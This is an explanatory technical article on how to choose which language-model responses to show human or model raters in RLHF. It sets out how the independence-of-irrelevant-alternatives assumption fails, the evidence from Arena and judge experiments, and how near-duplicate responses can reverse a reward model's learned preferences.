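# Choosing which responses to show raters when the choice model may be misspecified

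## What is decided when responses are chosen for raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which nobody has managed to write as a formula. People choose between responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices and scores each response, and the language model then trains on the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Economics matters most here because economists have spent decades modelling how people choose one thing from a set.

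Methods for deciding which responses raters should compare usually assume that the odds of a rater choosing one response over another stay the same whatever other responses are shown. Economists have known since 1960 that this assumption can fail badly. Sellers face much the same problem when they choose which products to show customers, and researchers in revenue management have developed ways to cope with it.

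### One query, from prompt to trained model

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" as an example. The developer samples several responses from a language model. Some answer only that he did not, while others add a clause about the Manhattan Project. The developer shows two or more of them to a rater (a person, or a language model standing in for one), who picks a favourite. The responses shown are the menu, and the prompt and its menu together make one query.

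A single choice carries little information. Lambert points out that the chosen response need only be better than the others shown, and that sometimes all of them are wrong. Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly reduced these answers to a win or loss before training.

From many such picks the developer fits the reward model. The language model then generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the language model, seen as a distribution over responses) that maximises

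$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(x)$ is the score of response $x$, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Raters never look at most of the responses scored in this stage, so a mistake in the reward model can pass into the language model without anyone noticing.

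The developer first decides how many responses to show. The usual number is two. ChatGPT has shown its users pairs, and so does Arena, a public site for comparing models. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures at once. Xu and colleagues note that some researchers ask raters to choose from a longer list or rank the whole list. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but the rater has to read all nine. Even a single pick from four can carry up to two bits of information, compared with at most one for a pick from two.

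The designer must also decide which responses to show together. Ten sampled responses yield 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 sets of four, and no budget covers them all for every prompt. Drawing at random is easy, but it can waste a query. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen with two responses so close in content that any preference between them would be mostly noise. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, chose its pairs after the responses had been scored, matching the highest-rated response to each prompt with a random lower-rated one.

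The last decision is whether earlier answers guide the selection. Vendors tend to deliver human comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, that runs for six weeks, and Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Developers prefer comparisons among responses from the current model or its close relatives, so the pool of responses changes from batch to batch, even if the rule for drawing from it stays the same. Active query selection instead uses earlier answers to choose the next menu, for instance by picking responses whose order is still in doubt. It is hard to know how much the large companies do this. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

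### The multinomial logit and its hidden assumption

To compare possible menus, a developer needs to predict how raters would answer each one. A choice model is a rule that makes these predictions by giving, for any set of options, the probability that a chooser takes each option in it. Even ten responses form 1,013 different sets of two or more, and a table of choice probabilities for all of them would have 4,097 entries free to vary.

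The multinomial logit (MNL) replaces that table with one score per option. If option $i$ has score $r_i$, then the probability that a chooser takes it from the set $S$ is

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}}.$$

With two options this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the standard choice for reward models:

$$P(i\mid\{i,j\})=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

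Only differences between scores matter. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time. To fit the scores, the developer minimises the sum of $-\ln P$ over all recorded picks. A pick that the model gave a 73% probability adds 0.31 to that sum, whereas the opposite pick would add 1.31 and change the scores more.

So ten responses need nine free numbers instead of 4,097, and scores learned from pairs yield a prediction for every larger menu. This saving comes from assumptions about how people choose. In the standard derivation, which Xu and colleagues give, a chooser's liking for an option is its score plus a random term, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The random terms are drawn independently for every option from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed, bell-like curve. The econometrics chapter *Multiple Choice*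 says that economists adopt the Gumbel distribution for the algebra and that nobody has to believe it literally. The independence assumption is more dangerous, because it means that a rater's unexpected fondness for one response doesn't carry over at all to another, even one that differs by a single word.

The consequence takes two lines to derive. Divide the probabilities of two options in the same set:

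$$\frac{P(i\mid S)}{P(j\mid S)}=\frac{e^{r_i}\big/\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}}{e^{r_j}\big/\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}}$$

$$=e^{r_i-r_j}.$$

The sums cancel, so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in $S$. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

IIA also implies the logit formula, which the psychologist Duncan Luce derived from it in 1959, as *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) recounts. Each option gets a weight equal to its odds against a fixed reference option. If those odds never change, an option's probability in any set must be its weight divided by the sum of the weights in that set. A developer who believes IIA therefore has little choice but to use the logit, just as adopting the logit means accepting IIA.

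### Red bus, blue bus

The standard counterexample is about commuting. In the version Bierlaire teaches in *Nested logit*, a car and a bus take equally long and only travel time matters, so the logit gives each of them half the travellers. If the bus company then paints some of its buses blue, a blue bus takes as long as a red one and gets the same score, so the logit gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus a third each. The predicted share of bus travel rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although only the colour of some buses has changed.

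Real drivers would keep driving after the blue bus was added, so the sensible prediction is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. The odds of car against red bus then change from 1:1 to 2:1, so IIA is false. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, a year after Luce's book. McFadden's version uses a pony and two bicycles, and Xu and colleagues apply the objection to text with three guesses at someone's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". A language model sampled several times on one prompt readily produces near-duplicates, meaning responses so alike that raters who like one tend to like the other, so this problem is common in rater queries.

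*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) distinguishes two reasons IIA can fail. One is that the population is mixed. Suppose half the raters favour brevity and half favour detail, and each rater obeys IIA. A brevity rater prefers the short answer to any long one at odds of 9:1, and a detail rater has the opposite odds. Shown one short and one long answer, the raters as a group split evenly. If a near-duplicate of the long answer is added, brevity raters choose the short answer 9 times in 11 and detail raters choose it 1 time in 19. Across all raters, the short answer gets 44% and each long one gets 28%. The odds between the short answer and the original long one have moved from 1:1 to about 1.5:1, although no individual's odds have changed. This happens because the duplicate is chosen mainly by detail raters, who were also the main supporters of the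 original long answer.

The other reason is that the same person can value an option differently depending on what else is on the menu, which is called a context effect. For example, adding a clearly inferior version of an option can make that option look better (asymmetric dominance), and people often choose the middle of a range, such as the medium-priced bottle of wine (the compromise effect).

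In a mixture of people who each obey IIA, adding options to the menu cannot raise an existing option's share, because it cannot raise that option's probability for any person in the mixture. Economists call this property regularity. If an option gains share when the menu grows, a mixture of people who obey IIA cannot fully explain the choices.

Even then, an apparent context effect may come from differences in who saw which menu. Tomlinson and colleagues give an example in which one quarter of the population are cat people and three quarters are dog people, and dog people more often see a menu that also includes a fish. The recorded share choosing "dog" rises from 1/2 to 7/10 when the fish is included, but it would have been 5/8 on both menus if everyone had seen both. They suspect a similar problem in two surveys of San Francisco travellers, where the apparent context effects stopped being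 statistically significant once the model included the travellers' characteristics. The effects persisted in Expedia hotel bookings. A developer who sends some menus to specialists and others to generalists could create the same kind of false context effect, and assigning menus to raters at random avoids this.

McFadden points out that one person whose tastes vary from one occasion to the next is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed tastes. If each rater answers only once, we cannot tell from their choices whether raters disagree with each other about brevity or each rater's own preference keeps changing.

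### Models in which the odds can move

The nested logit sorts options into groups, so that options within a group compete mostly with each other. In the bus example with equal scores, the car's share is $1/(1+2^{\tau})$, where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how different travellers find the buses. Setting $\tau=1$ gives the logit's 1/3, and as $\tau$ falls towards 0 the share approaches the sensible 1/2. The odds between a bus and a car can now depend on how many buses there are, but whoever uses the model has to know the groups.

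The mixed logit describes a population of several types of chooser, each following its own logit. If type $t$ makes up a share $\pi_t$ of the population and gives option $i$ the score $r_{i,t}$, then

$$P(i\mid S)=\sum_t \pi_t\,\frac{e^{r_{i,t}}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_{k,t}}}.$$

The brevity and detail raters above form a mixed logit with two types. The modeler doesn't have to specify in advance which responses are similar, because similar responses are those that each type scores alike. The model still satisfies regularity.

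A ranking-based choice model is a probability distribution over complete rankings of the options, and each chooser takes the available option they rank highest. In the bus example, half the travellers rank the car first, a quarter rank the red bus first, then the blue bus, then the car, and a quarter rank the blue bus first, then the red bus, then the car. Ranking-based models cover every pattern of choice that stable tastes can produce, including those of mixed logits, and exclude only context effects. The drawback is that the number of rankings grows quickly, from six for three options to more than 3.6 million for ten.

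### What makes a choice model misspecified

A choice model is misspecified when no value of its parameters reproduces the true choice probabilities. More data can improve the parameter estimates but cannot remove this mismatch, which comes from the form of the model.

In the bus example, the fitted scores depend on which menus the developer shows. If every query offers two options, all three pairs split evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model with equal scores fits them exactly. If every query offers all three, a logit again fits exactly, but with the car ahead of each bus by $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. No single set of scores fits both cases. If half the queries show the car with one bus (red and blue equally often) and half show all three, the fitted gap converges to 0.35 with unlimited data. This gives the car a predicted share of 59% in the pairs and 41% in the triples, while its true share is 50%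 in both.

The choice model can also be misspecified when raters only compare pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so if raters prefer A to B at 3:1 and B to C at 3:1, the model predicts that they prefer A to C at 9:1. Real raters' preferences may not follow this pattern.

### The shop's version of the problem

A shop with limited shelf space has a similar decision to make. Its products take sales from one another, especially when they are nearly identical. The owner doesn't know the customers' choice model and has to learn it from what they buy, which depends on what was on the shelf. Researchers call the set of products on offer an assortment, and they have studied how to choose it under choice models far richer than the logit.

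Customers can leave without buying, whereas a rater usually has to pick something (Arena is an exception and accepts a tie). More importantly, the seller wants revenue from the set, while the developer earns nothing from a rater's pick and wants only the information in it. A product that 99 customers in 100 would buy is valuable to the seller, but a set of responses from which 99 raters in 100 would pick the same one gives the developer at most 0.08 bits per answer, compared with a possible 1 bit when raters split evenly between two.

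## Do raters' odds between two responses depend on what else is shown?

When language models stand in for human raters, the odds between two responses depend on what else is shown at least some of the time. For human raters, votes on pairs imply that the odds must change in some cases, but there is little direct evidence from menus of more than two responses.

To test IIA directly, we change the rest of the menu and check whether the odds of A against B stay the same, which requires menus of three or more. With pairs alone, we can only test whether odds multiply along a chain. Suppose raters shown pairs prefer A to B at 3:1, B to C at 3:1, and A to C at only 5:1 rather than 9:1. In a menu of all three, the odds always multiply, because $P(A)/P(C)$ equals $P(A)/P(B)$ times $P(B)/P(C)$ whatever the shares are. So at least one pair must have different odds in that menu than it had alone, which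 violates IIA. The pairwise data don't show which odds change or in which direction. IIA can also fail when the pairwise odds do multiply, as in the bus example, where all three pairs split evenly.

### Human votes on pairs

Most of the evidence from people comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors vote between responses from two unnamed models. Its leaderboard gives each model one Bradley-Terry score, so the options here are models, and each model's responses differ from prompt to prompt.

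Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed about 1.8 million of these votes, covering 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before using any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model (GPT-4 from March and from June 2023, say), two sizes of one generation (Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters), two generations from one lab, or unrelated. Fixing the labels first matters, because pair votes alone cannot reveal which options' random terms move together. They then gave each kind of pair a multiplier $k$:

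$$\ln\frac{P(i\mid\{i,j\})}{P(j\mid\{i,j\})}=k_{ij}\,(r_i-r_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $k$ is 1 for unrelated pairs. Bradley-Terry requires $k=1$ everywhere. A larger $k$ means that votes are more lopsided, or more decisive, than the two scores imply.

| Pair of models | $k$, ties left out (95% interval) | $k$, ties kept | $k$, 2025 votes | Implied noise correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
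| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.21 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 | 0.37 |
| Generations from one lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.13 | 1.17 | 0.20 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% win rate into 57%, and a predicted 70% into 76%. For example, the larger Llama 3 beats the smaller one in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues compared direct and implied results in this way for every pair with at least three shared opponents, without fitting $k$. The direct log-odds were 1.28 times the implied ones for two versions of the same model, 1.23 times for two sizes, 1.10 times for models from the same lab, and 0.99 times for unrelated models.

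The last column of the table comes from reading $k$ as correlated noise. Suppose that the random terms of $i$ and $j$, which the logit takes to be independent, are instead normal, with common variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho_{ij}$. The difference between the two then has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho_{ij})$, which shrinks as the correlation grows, so the same score gap decides more of the votes. If unrelated models have correlation $\rho_0$, then

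$$k_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho_{ij}}}.$$

A voter who dislikes bulleted lists marks down both versions of a model that often uses them, so the dislike cancels and the vote depends on the few details where the versions differ. The correlations in the table assume $\rho_0=0$, but unrelated models probably share some quirks too. With $\rho_0=0.3$, the correlation for versions rises from 0.47 to 0.63.

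The nested logit produces the same multiplier, with $k=1/\tau$ for two options in one group, where $\tau$ is the parameter from the bus example. A $k$ of 1.37 means $\tau=0.73$. If raters saw two versions of one model alongside an unrelated model, all with equal scores, they would pick the unrelated model 38% of the time, compared with 33% under the logit and 50% if the two versions were interchangeable. Arena shows only two responses at a time, so we can't test this prediction with its votes.

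Chance is unlikely to explain why votes between related models are more decisive in the main data ($p<10^{-21}$, even after allowing for extra scatter in the votes). The size of the effect is less certain. The estimate for versions rests on 17 pairs and depends on how ties are handled, and ties made up 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. The newer data (about 136,000 votes on 53 models from 2025) show an effect in the same direction. The three newer multipliers jointly differ from 1 ($p=0.004$), but each one's interval reaches 1 or nearly does.

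Timing and prompt topic don't seem to explain the effect well. Arena often pits a new model against its predecessor just after launch, but giving every model a separate score for every week leaves the multipliers almost unchanged. Related models might also be good at the same kinds of prompt. Letting scores vary across 20 prompt topics didn't remove the effect, although prompts within such broad topics still vary a lot. Bakshi and colleagues cannot tell whether the noise is shared within a single vote or whether voters differ in their taste for features that related models share.

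Whether responses look similar seems to matter more than whether they share a maker. In the 2025 votes, similarity of wording predicted decisiveness so well that adding the family labels improved the prediction very little. In the 2024 votes, formatting was the best single predictor, and the family labels still improved the prediction. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both years.

A different test on Arena votes also rejects a single score per model. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, used the fact that under Bradley-Terry the log-odds around any loop of models (A against B, B against C, C against A) must sum to zero. Among 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds came from loops that did not sum to zero, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone ($p=0.008$). After correcting for noise, the best set of scores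 loses only about 0.0013 bits per vote. Xing warns that pooling votes over prompts and voters can produce nonzero sums by itself. Xing's proposed cause, limited attention, predicts that votes look less decisive between models that are hard to tell apart, which fits poorly with the other result, where votes between related models look more decisive.

These effects change the leaderboard little. When Bakshi and colleagues refitted the scores with the multipliers, the average model moved by 2.2 points on Arena's Elo scale, the largest move was 8, and no two closely related models swapped places. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the order. Without the multipliers, however, the predicted log-odds between related models are about 9% too close to zero. Multipliers fitted to the 2024 votes and then held fixed gave no detectable improvement in predicting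 2025 winners.

Arena's votes also differ from reward-model data. A reward model scores each response given its prompt, and developers often train it on pairs sampled from one language model. In the closest test with human votes, Bakshi and colleagues fitted a separate quality for each summary, using 177,467 comparisons of summaries, nearly all of Reddit posts. Pairs from the same model had a $k$ of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24). But the training portion of the data alone gave 1.02, and votes became less decisive as summaries grew more alike, the opposite of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right.

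### People with up to four responses on screen

PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, is a rare source of data on larger menus. Its 1,396 participants wrote a prompt, saw up to four short responses from models drawn at random from a pool of 21, and rated each on a slider from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated response in each of 7,990 menus as the participant's choice.

Ratings of related models on the same screen tend to rise and fall together, as they would if their noise were correlated. After subtracting each model's average rating, the correlation was 0.50 between two versions of one model, 0.33 between models from the same lab, 0.27 between two sizes of one model, and 0.14 between unrelated models. A response should therefore lose picks mainly to responses from related models.

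That effect is hard to see in the picks themselves. Adding another version of a model raised the log-odds of an outside model against the first version by 0.17 (interval −0.06 to 0.39). The shifts for sizes (−0.03) and for models from one lab (+0.04) were close to zero. Only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, showed a clear shift, of +0.40 (0.08 to 0.69), which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. PRISM contains only two pairs of versions. Its participants also rated each response on its own slider, and people who have to pick a single favourite might react more strongly to the other responses shown.

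### Model judges choosing among three

Researchers who use language models as judges can show them any menu of responses. Bakshi and colleagues had eight inexpensive models respond to 200 Arena prompts. The eight included four pairs of closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Four other models (GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.2) then picked the best response from menus of two or three, making 138,400 judgments in all.

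Take two siblings $S_1$ and $S_2$, an outsider $T$, and a stand-in $U$ from a third lab. The shift $\delta$ measures how the odds of $T$ against $S_1$ change when $S_2$ takes $U$'s place:

$$\delta=\ln\frac{P(T\mid\{S_1,S_2,T\})}{P(S_1\mid\{S_1,S_2,T\})}-\ln\frac{P(T\mid\{S_1,U,T\})}{P(S_1\mid\{S_1,U,T\})}.$$

Under IIA, $\delta=0$. If $S_2$ takes picks mainly from its sibling, $\delta$ is positive, and for interchangeable siblings it would reach $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

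A judge that sometimes picks the first response regardless of content can produce a false shift. It pulls every share towards a third, which distorts the comparison if $U$ is much stronger or weaker than $S_2$. So besides rotating the order of the responses, Bakshi and colleagues chose a $U$ that matched $S_2$ in strength.

With choices pooled over prompts, the average shift was +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16), and the four judges' estimates ranged from +0.07 to +0.14. A shift of +0.10 moves an even contest between $T$ and $S_1$ to about 52.5 against 47.5. Interchangeable siblings would cause a shift about seven times as large, but these siblings' responses were far from identical.

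A nested logit fitted to each judge gives mostly the same result. In menus of three, $\tau$ was below 1 in seven of eight combinations of judge and sibling type. The exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 judging different sizes of one model, where the larger sibling took picks from the outsider instead.

### The same test, one prompt at a time

Pooling over prompts can create a positive $\delta$ even if a judge obeys IIA on every prompt, just as pooling over brevity and detail raters did earlier. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for poetry. The judge prefers either sibling to $T$ at 3:1 on code and $T$ to either sibling at 3:1 on poetry, and $U$ is always as strong as $T$. With $U$ in the menu, $S_1$ gets 60% of the picks on code and 14% on poetry, or 37% overall, and $T$ gets 31% overall. With $S_2$ in place of $U$, $S_1$ gets 31% overall and $T$ gets 37%. That gives $\delta=0.33$,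 although on each prompt the odds of $T$ against $S_1$ are the same with either menu.

Something like this happened in the experiment. When a model won a larger share of its contests on a prompt, its sibling tended to as well. The correlation between their shares was 0.35 for sibling versions and 0.27 for sibling sizes, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues compared odds only within prompts, the average shift fell to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.09.

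The within-prompt shift is the relevant one for a reward model, which assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to response $y$ given prompt $x$. Such a model can score both siblings high on code and low on poetry, so the pooled shift isn't a problem for it. Only a shift within a prompt shows that no such scores can fit the judges' choices. The estimates varied by judge. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each had a within-prompt shift of +0.12, with intervals above zero, while the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (−0.04) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (−0.10) were negative and uncertain. A developer who uses a single model judge should care more about that judge's shift than about the average of the four.

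The +0.03 also shouldn't be assumed to hold for people, because a single model judge lacks an obvious source of variety among human raters. The reward model is given the prompt but not the rater's identity, so a mixture of raters who prefer brevity and raters who prefer detail would still shift the odds within a prompt.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. If a model's picks came from one score per item plus independent noise, then whenever it picked A over B and B over C at least half the time, it would pick A over C at least as often as it made either of those picks. All seven models broke this rule by more than sampling noise can explain, even when the wording and the order of the items were held fixed.

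A mixture of several orderings often predicted the picks better, although one ordering got nearly all the weight in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. If a model also judges responses by a mixture of orderings, its odds between two responses to the same prompt could change with the other responses shown, as they would for a group of people with different orderings. Chawla and colleagues used only pairs, so this remains a conjecture.

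### Other menus put to language models

The first tests of this kind on language models drew on consumer research. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and another had the reverse. Adding a third candidate with two years and five, worse than the first on both, made the models choose the first candidate more often. This happened in all six jobs tested with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4, and a prompt warning about the effect didn't reliably remove it. Such gains violate regularity, so a mixture of choosers who each obey IIA can't produce them.

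Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found something similar with exam questions in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*. They had five models, all now old, rank the four options of multiple-choice questions, then removed one option and asked again. When the removed option was a wrong answer, the models scored between 65 and 81 on a scale where 100 means that the remaining three options kept their order.

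In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models judge three AI responses to the same UltraFeedback prompt together, first A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.1% for the 70-billion one. When the third response was listed first instead of last, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. These are the right kind of data for a reward model, but Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the order reverses when the same three responses are judged again, so it is hard to know how many of the reversals come from changing the third response and how many from inconsistent judging.

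Some research on "context effects" varies the wording around the options, not the options themselves. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 language models choose between a standard and a premium product in 140,000 trials. The average model was more than twice as likely to take the premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as an indulgence than when it framed it as practical. The menu always held two options, so the experiment doesn't test IIA, but it does show that anyone comparing menus has to keep the surrounding wording the same.

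The cleanest measurement of a menu effect in a model comes from classification rather than rating. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. They preregistered their hypotheses, made 299,463 calls, and repeated menus to measure the noise. In each test, they first offered Jev the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third.

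Every kind of added label changed the odds between the first two labels by more than the noise, even unrelated labels that received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a label similar to the rival raised the log-odds of the correct label against the rival by 0.10. Adding a paraphrase of the rival raised them by 0.37 (0.34 to 0.40), about half the 0.69 expected from a perfect duplicate. Adding a label similar to the correct one had no clear effect, so the pattern is competition between similar options rather than the decoy effect found in the hiring study.

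Rajput and colleagues compared odds on the same text, so pooling cannot explain these shifts. But labels are only a few words long and Jev doesn't judge responses, so the results are at best a hint about model judges. The researchers also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This almost eliminated the dependence on which other labels were shown, but the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's pick from the full list.

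## How can near-duplicate responses reverse what a reward model learns?

When a menu holds several near-duplicates, the raters who like them split their picks among them. A logit model fitted to those picks gives each near-duplicate a low score and can rank them below a response that most raters like less. Xu and colleagues first made this argument about reward models and traced the failure to IIA. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) showed that near-duplicates can also change the fitted order when raters only compare pairs.

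### How a majority loses

Xu and colleagues imagine a population with two types of rater and two types of response, such as conservatives and liberals choosing among political commentaries. Each rater values all responses of their own type equally and places no value on the others, so they pick at random among the responses on the menu that match their type.

Suppose 60% of raters are type 1, and the menu holds two type 1 responses and one type 2 response. The type 1 raters split evenly, so the three responses get shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit can match these shares exactly. If $r_1$ is the score of each type 1 response and $r_2$ the score of the type 2 response, then

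$$r_2-r_1=\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}=\ln\frac{4}{3}\approx 0.29.$$

The reward model therefore predicts that the type 2 response would win 57% of direct comparisons with a type 1 response, when it would really win 40%. If every query had shown one response of each type, raters would have chosen type 1 60% of the time, and its learned reward would have been higher by $\ln(3/2)\approx 0.41$.

Training the language model on these scores magnifies the error. Under the usual training objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.29 multiplies the odds of a type 2 response by about 18. A language model that produced type 1 responses 80% of the time would then produce them 18% of the time after training. In Xu and colleagues' version, the weight on the reward grows with the dataset, and type 1 responses disappear in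 the limit. The same happens with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each pick from a large menu into several pairwise choices might be more robust, but whether it is depends on what the raters report. If the picked response counts as beating every other response on the menu, each type 1 response beats the type 2 response in 30% of queries and loses to it in 40%, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the same wrong gap of $\ln(4/3)$. A full ranking works better because type 1 raters place both of their responses above the type 2 response, so each type 1 response wins 60% of its comparisons with it. Developers often convert rankings into pairs, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

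### How large a majority has to be

The composition of a menu usually varies from query to query. Suppose a developer samples $n$ responses independently from a base model (the language model before this stage of training) that produces type 1 responses with probability $\zeta$. Menus with only one type carry no information about the gap between types. On a mixed menu, a type 1 response wins whenever the rater is type 1, however many type 1 responses there are. A logit with equal scores would instead predict that type 1 wins in proportion to its share of the menu. Averaged over mixed menus, that share is

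$$F_n(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{n}}{1-\zeta^{n}-(1-\zeta)^{n}},$$

where the denominator is the probability that a menu is mixed. If the proportion of type 1 raters is below $F_n(\zeta)$, type 1 responses win less often than equal scores predict, and the fit pushes their score below that of type 2. A majority above $F_n(\zeta)$ keeps the right order.

| Responses on the menu | Majority needed, $\zeta=0.5$ | $\zeta=0.8$ | $\zeta=0.95$ |
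|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

When a base model produces type 1 responses 80% of the time and 60% of raters prefer type 1, a reward model fitted to pairs scores type 1 higher. With menus of three, the two types' scores tie, and with menus of four, type 2 scores about 0.30 higher. Xu and colleagues simulated this population 100 times. With enough data, training on pairs led to language models that consistently produced type 1 responses, while training on larger menus led to models that consistently produced type 2.

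The table also shows that a better base model makes the failure more likely. When the model more often produces the type of response most raters like, each mixed menu tends to contain more of those responses, and the majority's choices are split among them. As $\zeta$ approaches 1, nearly every mixed menu has one type 2 response and $n-1$ of type 1, and the share of raters who must prefer type 1 for the reward model to favour it approaches $(n-1)/n$, or 75% for menus of four. The error might not last through repeated rounds of training. Once the language model produces mostly type 2 responses, the next batch of menus splits the type 2 raters' choices instead, and a reward model fitted only to that batch would favour type 1 again.

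This population is an extreme case because its raters find responses of one type completely interchangeable. The nested logit also allows for partial interchangeability. Suppose every menu has two similar responses and one rival, and most raters prefer either similar response to the rival in a direct comparison. The fitted order then reverses only if the odds of that preference are below $2^{1-\tau}$. With full interchangeability ($\tau=0$), the limit is 2:1, so any majority under 67% is reversed. The Arena votes between two versions of one model implied a $\tau$ of about 0.73, which lowers the limit to about 1.2:1, or a majority of 55%. At that $\tau$, a 60% majority would keep the right order, but the similar response's fitted lead would shrink from 0.41 to 0.22.

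### The experiment with PaLM 2

To test this on a real reward model, Xu and colleagues trained one built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. They used only the Oppenheimer prompt, sampling responses from GPT-3.5, whose answers tended to be concise, and GPT-4, whose answers tended to be more informative. GPT-4 also stood in for the raters. In 70% of cases, its instructions described someone trying to learn about the question, and in the other 30%, someone looking for a concise answer.

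They made two training sets of 800 queries each. Every menu held one GPT-3.5 response, alongside one GPT-4 response in the first set and three in the second. The simulated raters picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time with either menu. Under IIA, a GPT-3.5 response that wins 30% of pairs should be picked only 12.5% of the time against three GPT-4 responses, so the simulated raters violated IIA heavily.

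The test used 1,000 pairs, each with one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The reward model trained on pairs gave the higher score to the rater's pick about 70% of the time, which matches the accuracy of always favouring GPT-4. The reward model trained on menus of four did so less than 50% of the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher. The test responses did not appear in training, so this model had learned to give the informative style lower scores in general.

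The calculation above predicts this result. With three GPT-4 responses on every menu of four, equal scores would give GPT-4 75% of the picks. It got about 70%, slightly too few to keep the right order, whereas an 80% majority should have been enough. The experiment shows that a neural reward model can fail in the way the theory describes, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Xu and colleagues report results for one prompt, though they say that others gave similar results. They simulated the raters with two instructions that effectively built in the two-type population, and they gave every menu the same three-to-one composition, chosen to produce the effect. Larger menus do occur outside experiments, for example in tools that suggest several replies to a customer service agent and use the agent's pick as training data.

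### Why pairs are not always safe

Xu and colleagues found that some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of raters' preferences, uses the language model's own log-probability of a response as its reward. If raters prefer type 1 to type 2 at 60:40, each type 1 response should get 1.5 times the probability of each type 2 response. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the base model, if there are 10 ways to word a type 1 response and 100 ways to word a type 2 response, the type 1 responses together get only $15/115$, or 13%, of the probability. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour ideas that take many words to express, since a long response can be worded in more ways.

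In pairwise comparisons from the two-type population, type 1 beats type 2 60% of the time, and responses of the same type split evenly. An ordinary reward model, which uses the Bradley-Terry model, fits these rates exactly. Procaccia and colleagues found populations that Bradley-Terry does not fit exactly, and for those the number of near-duplicates affects what the reward model learns.

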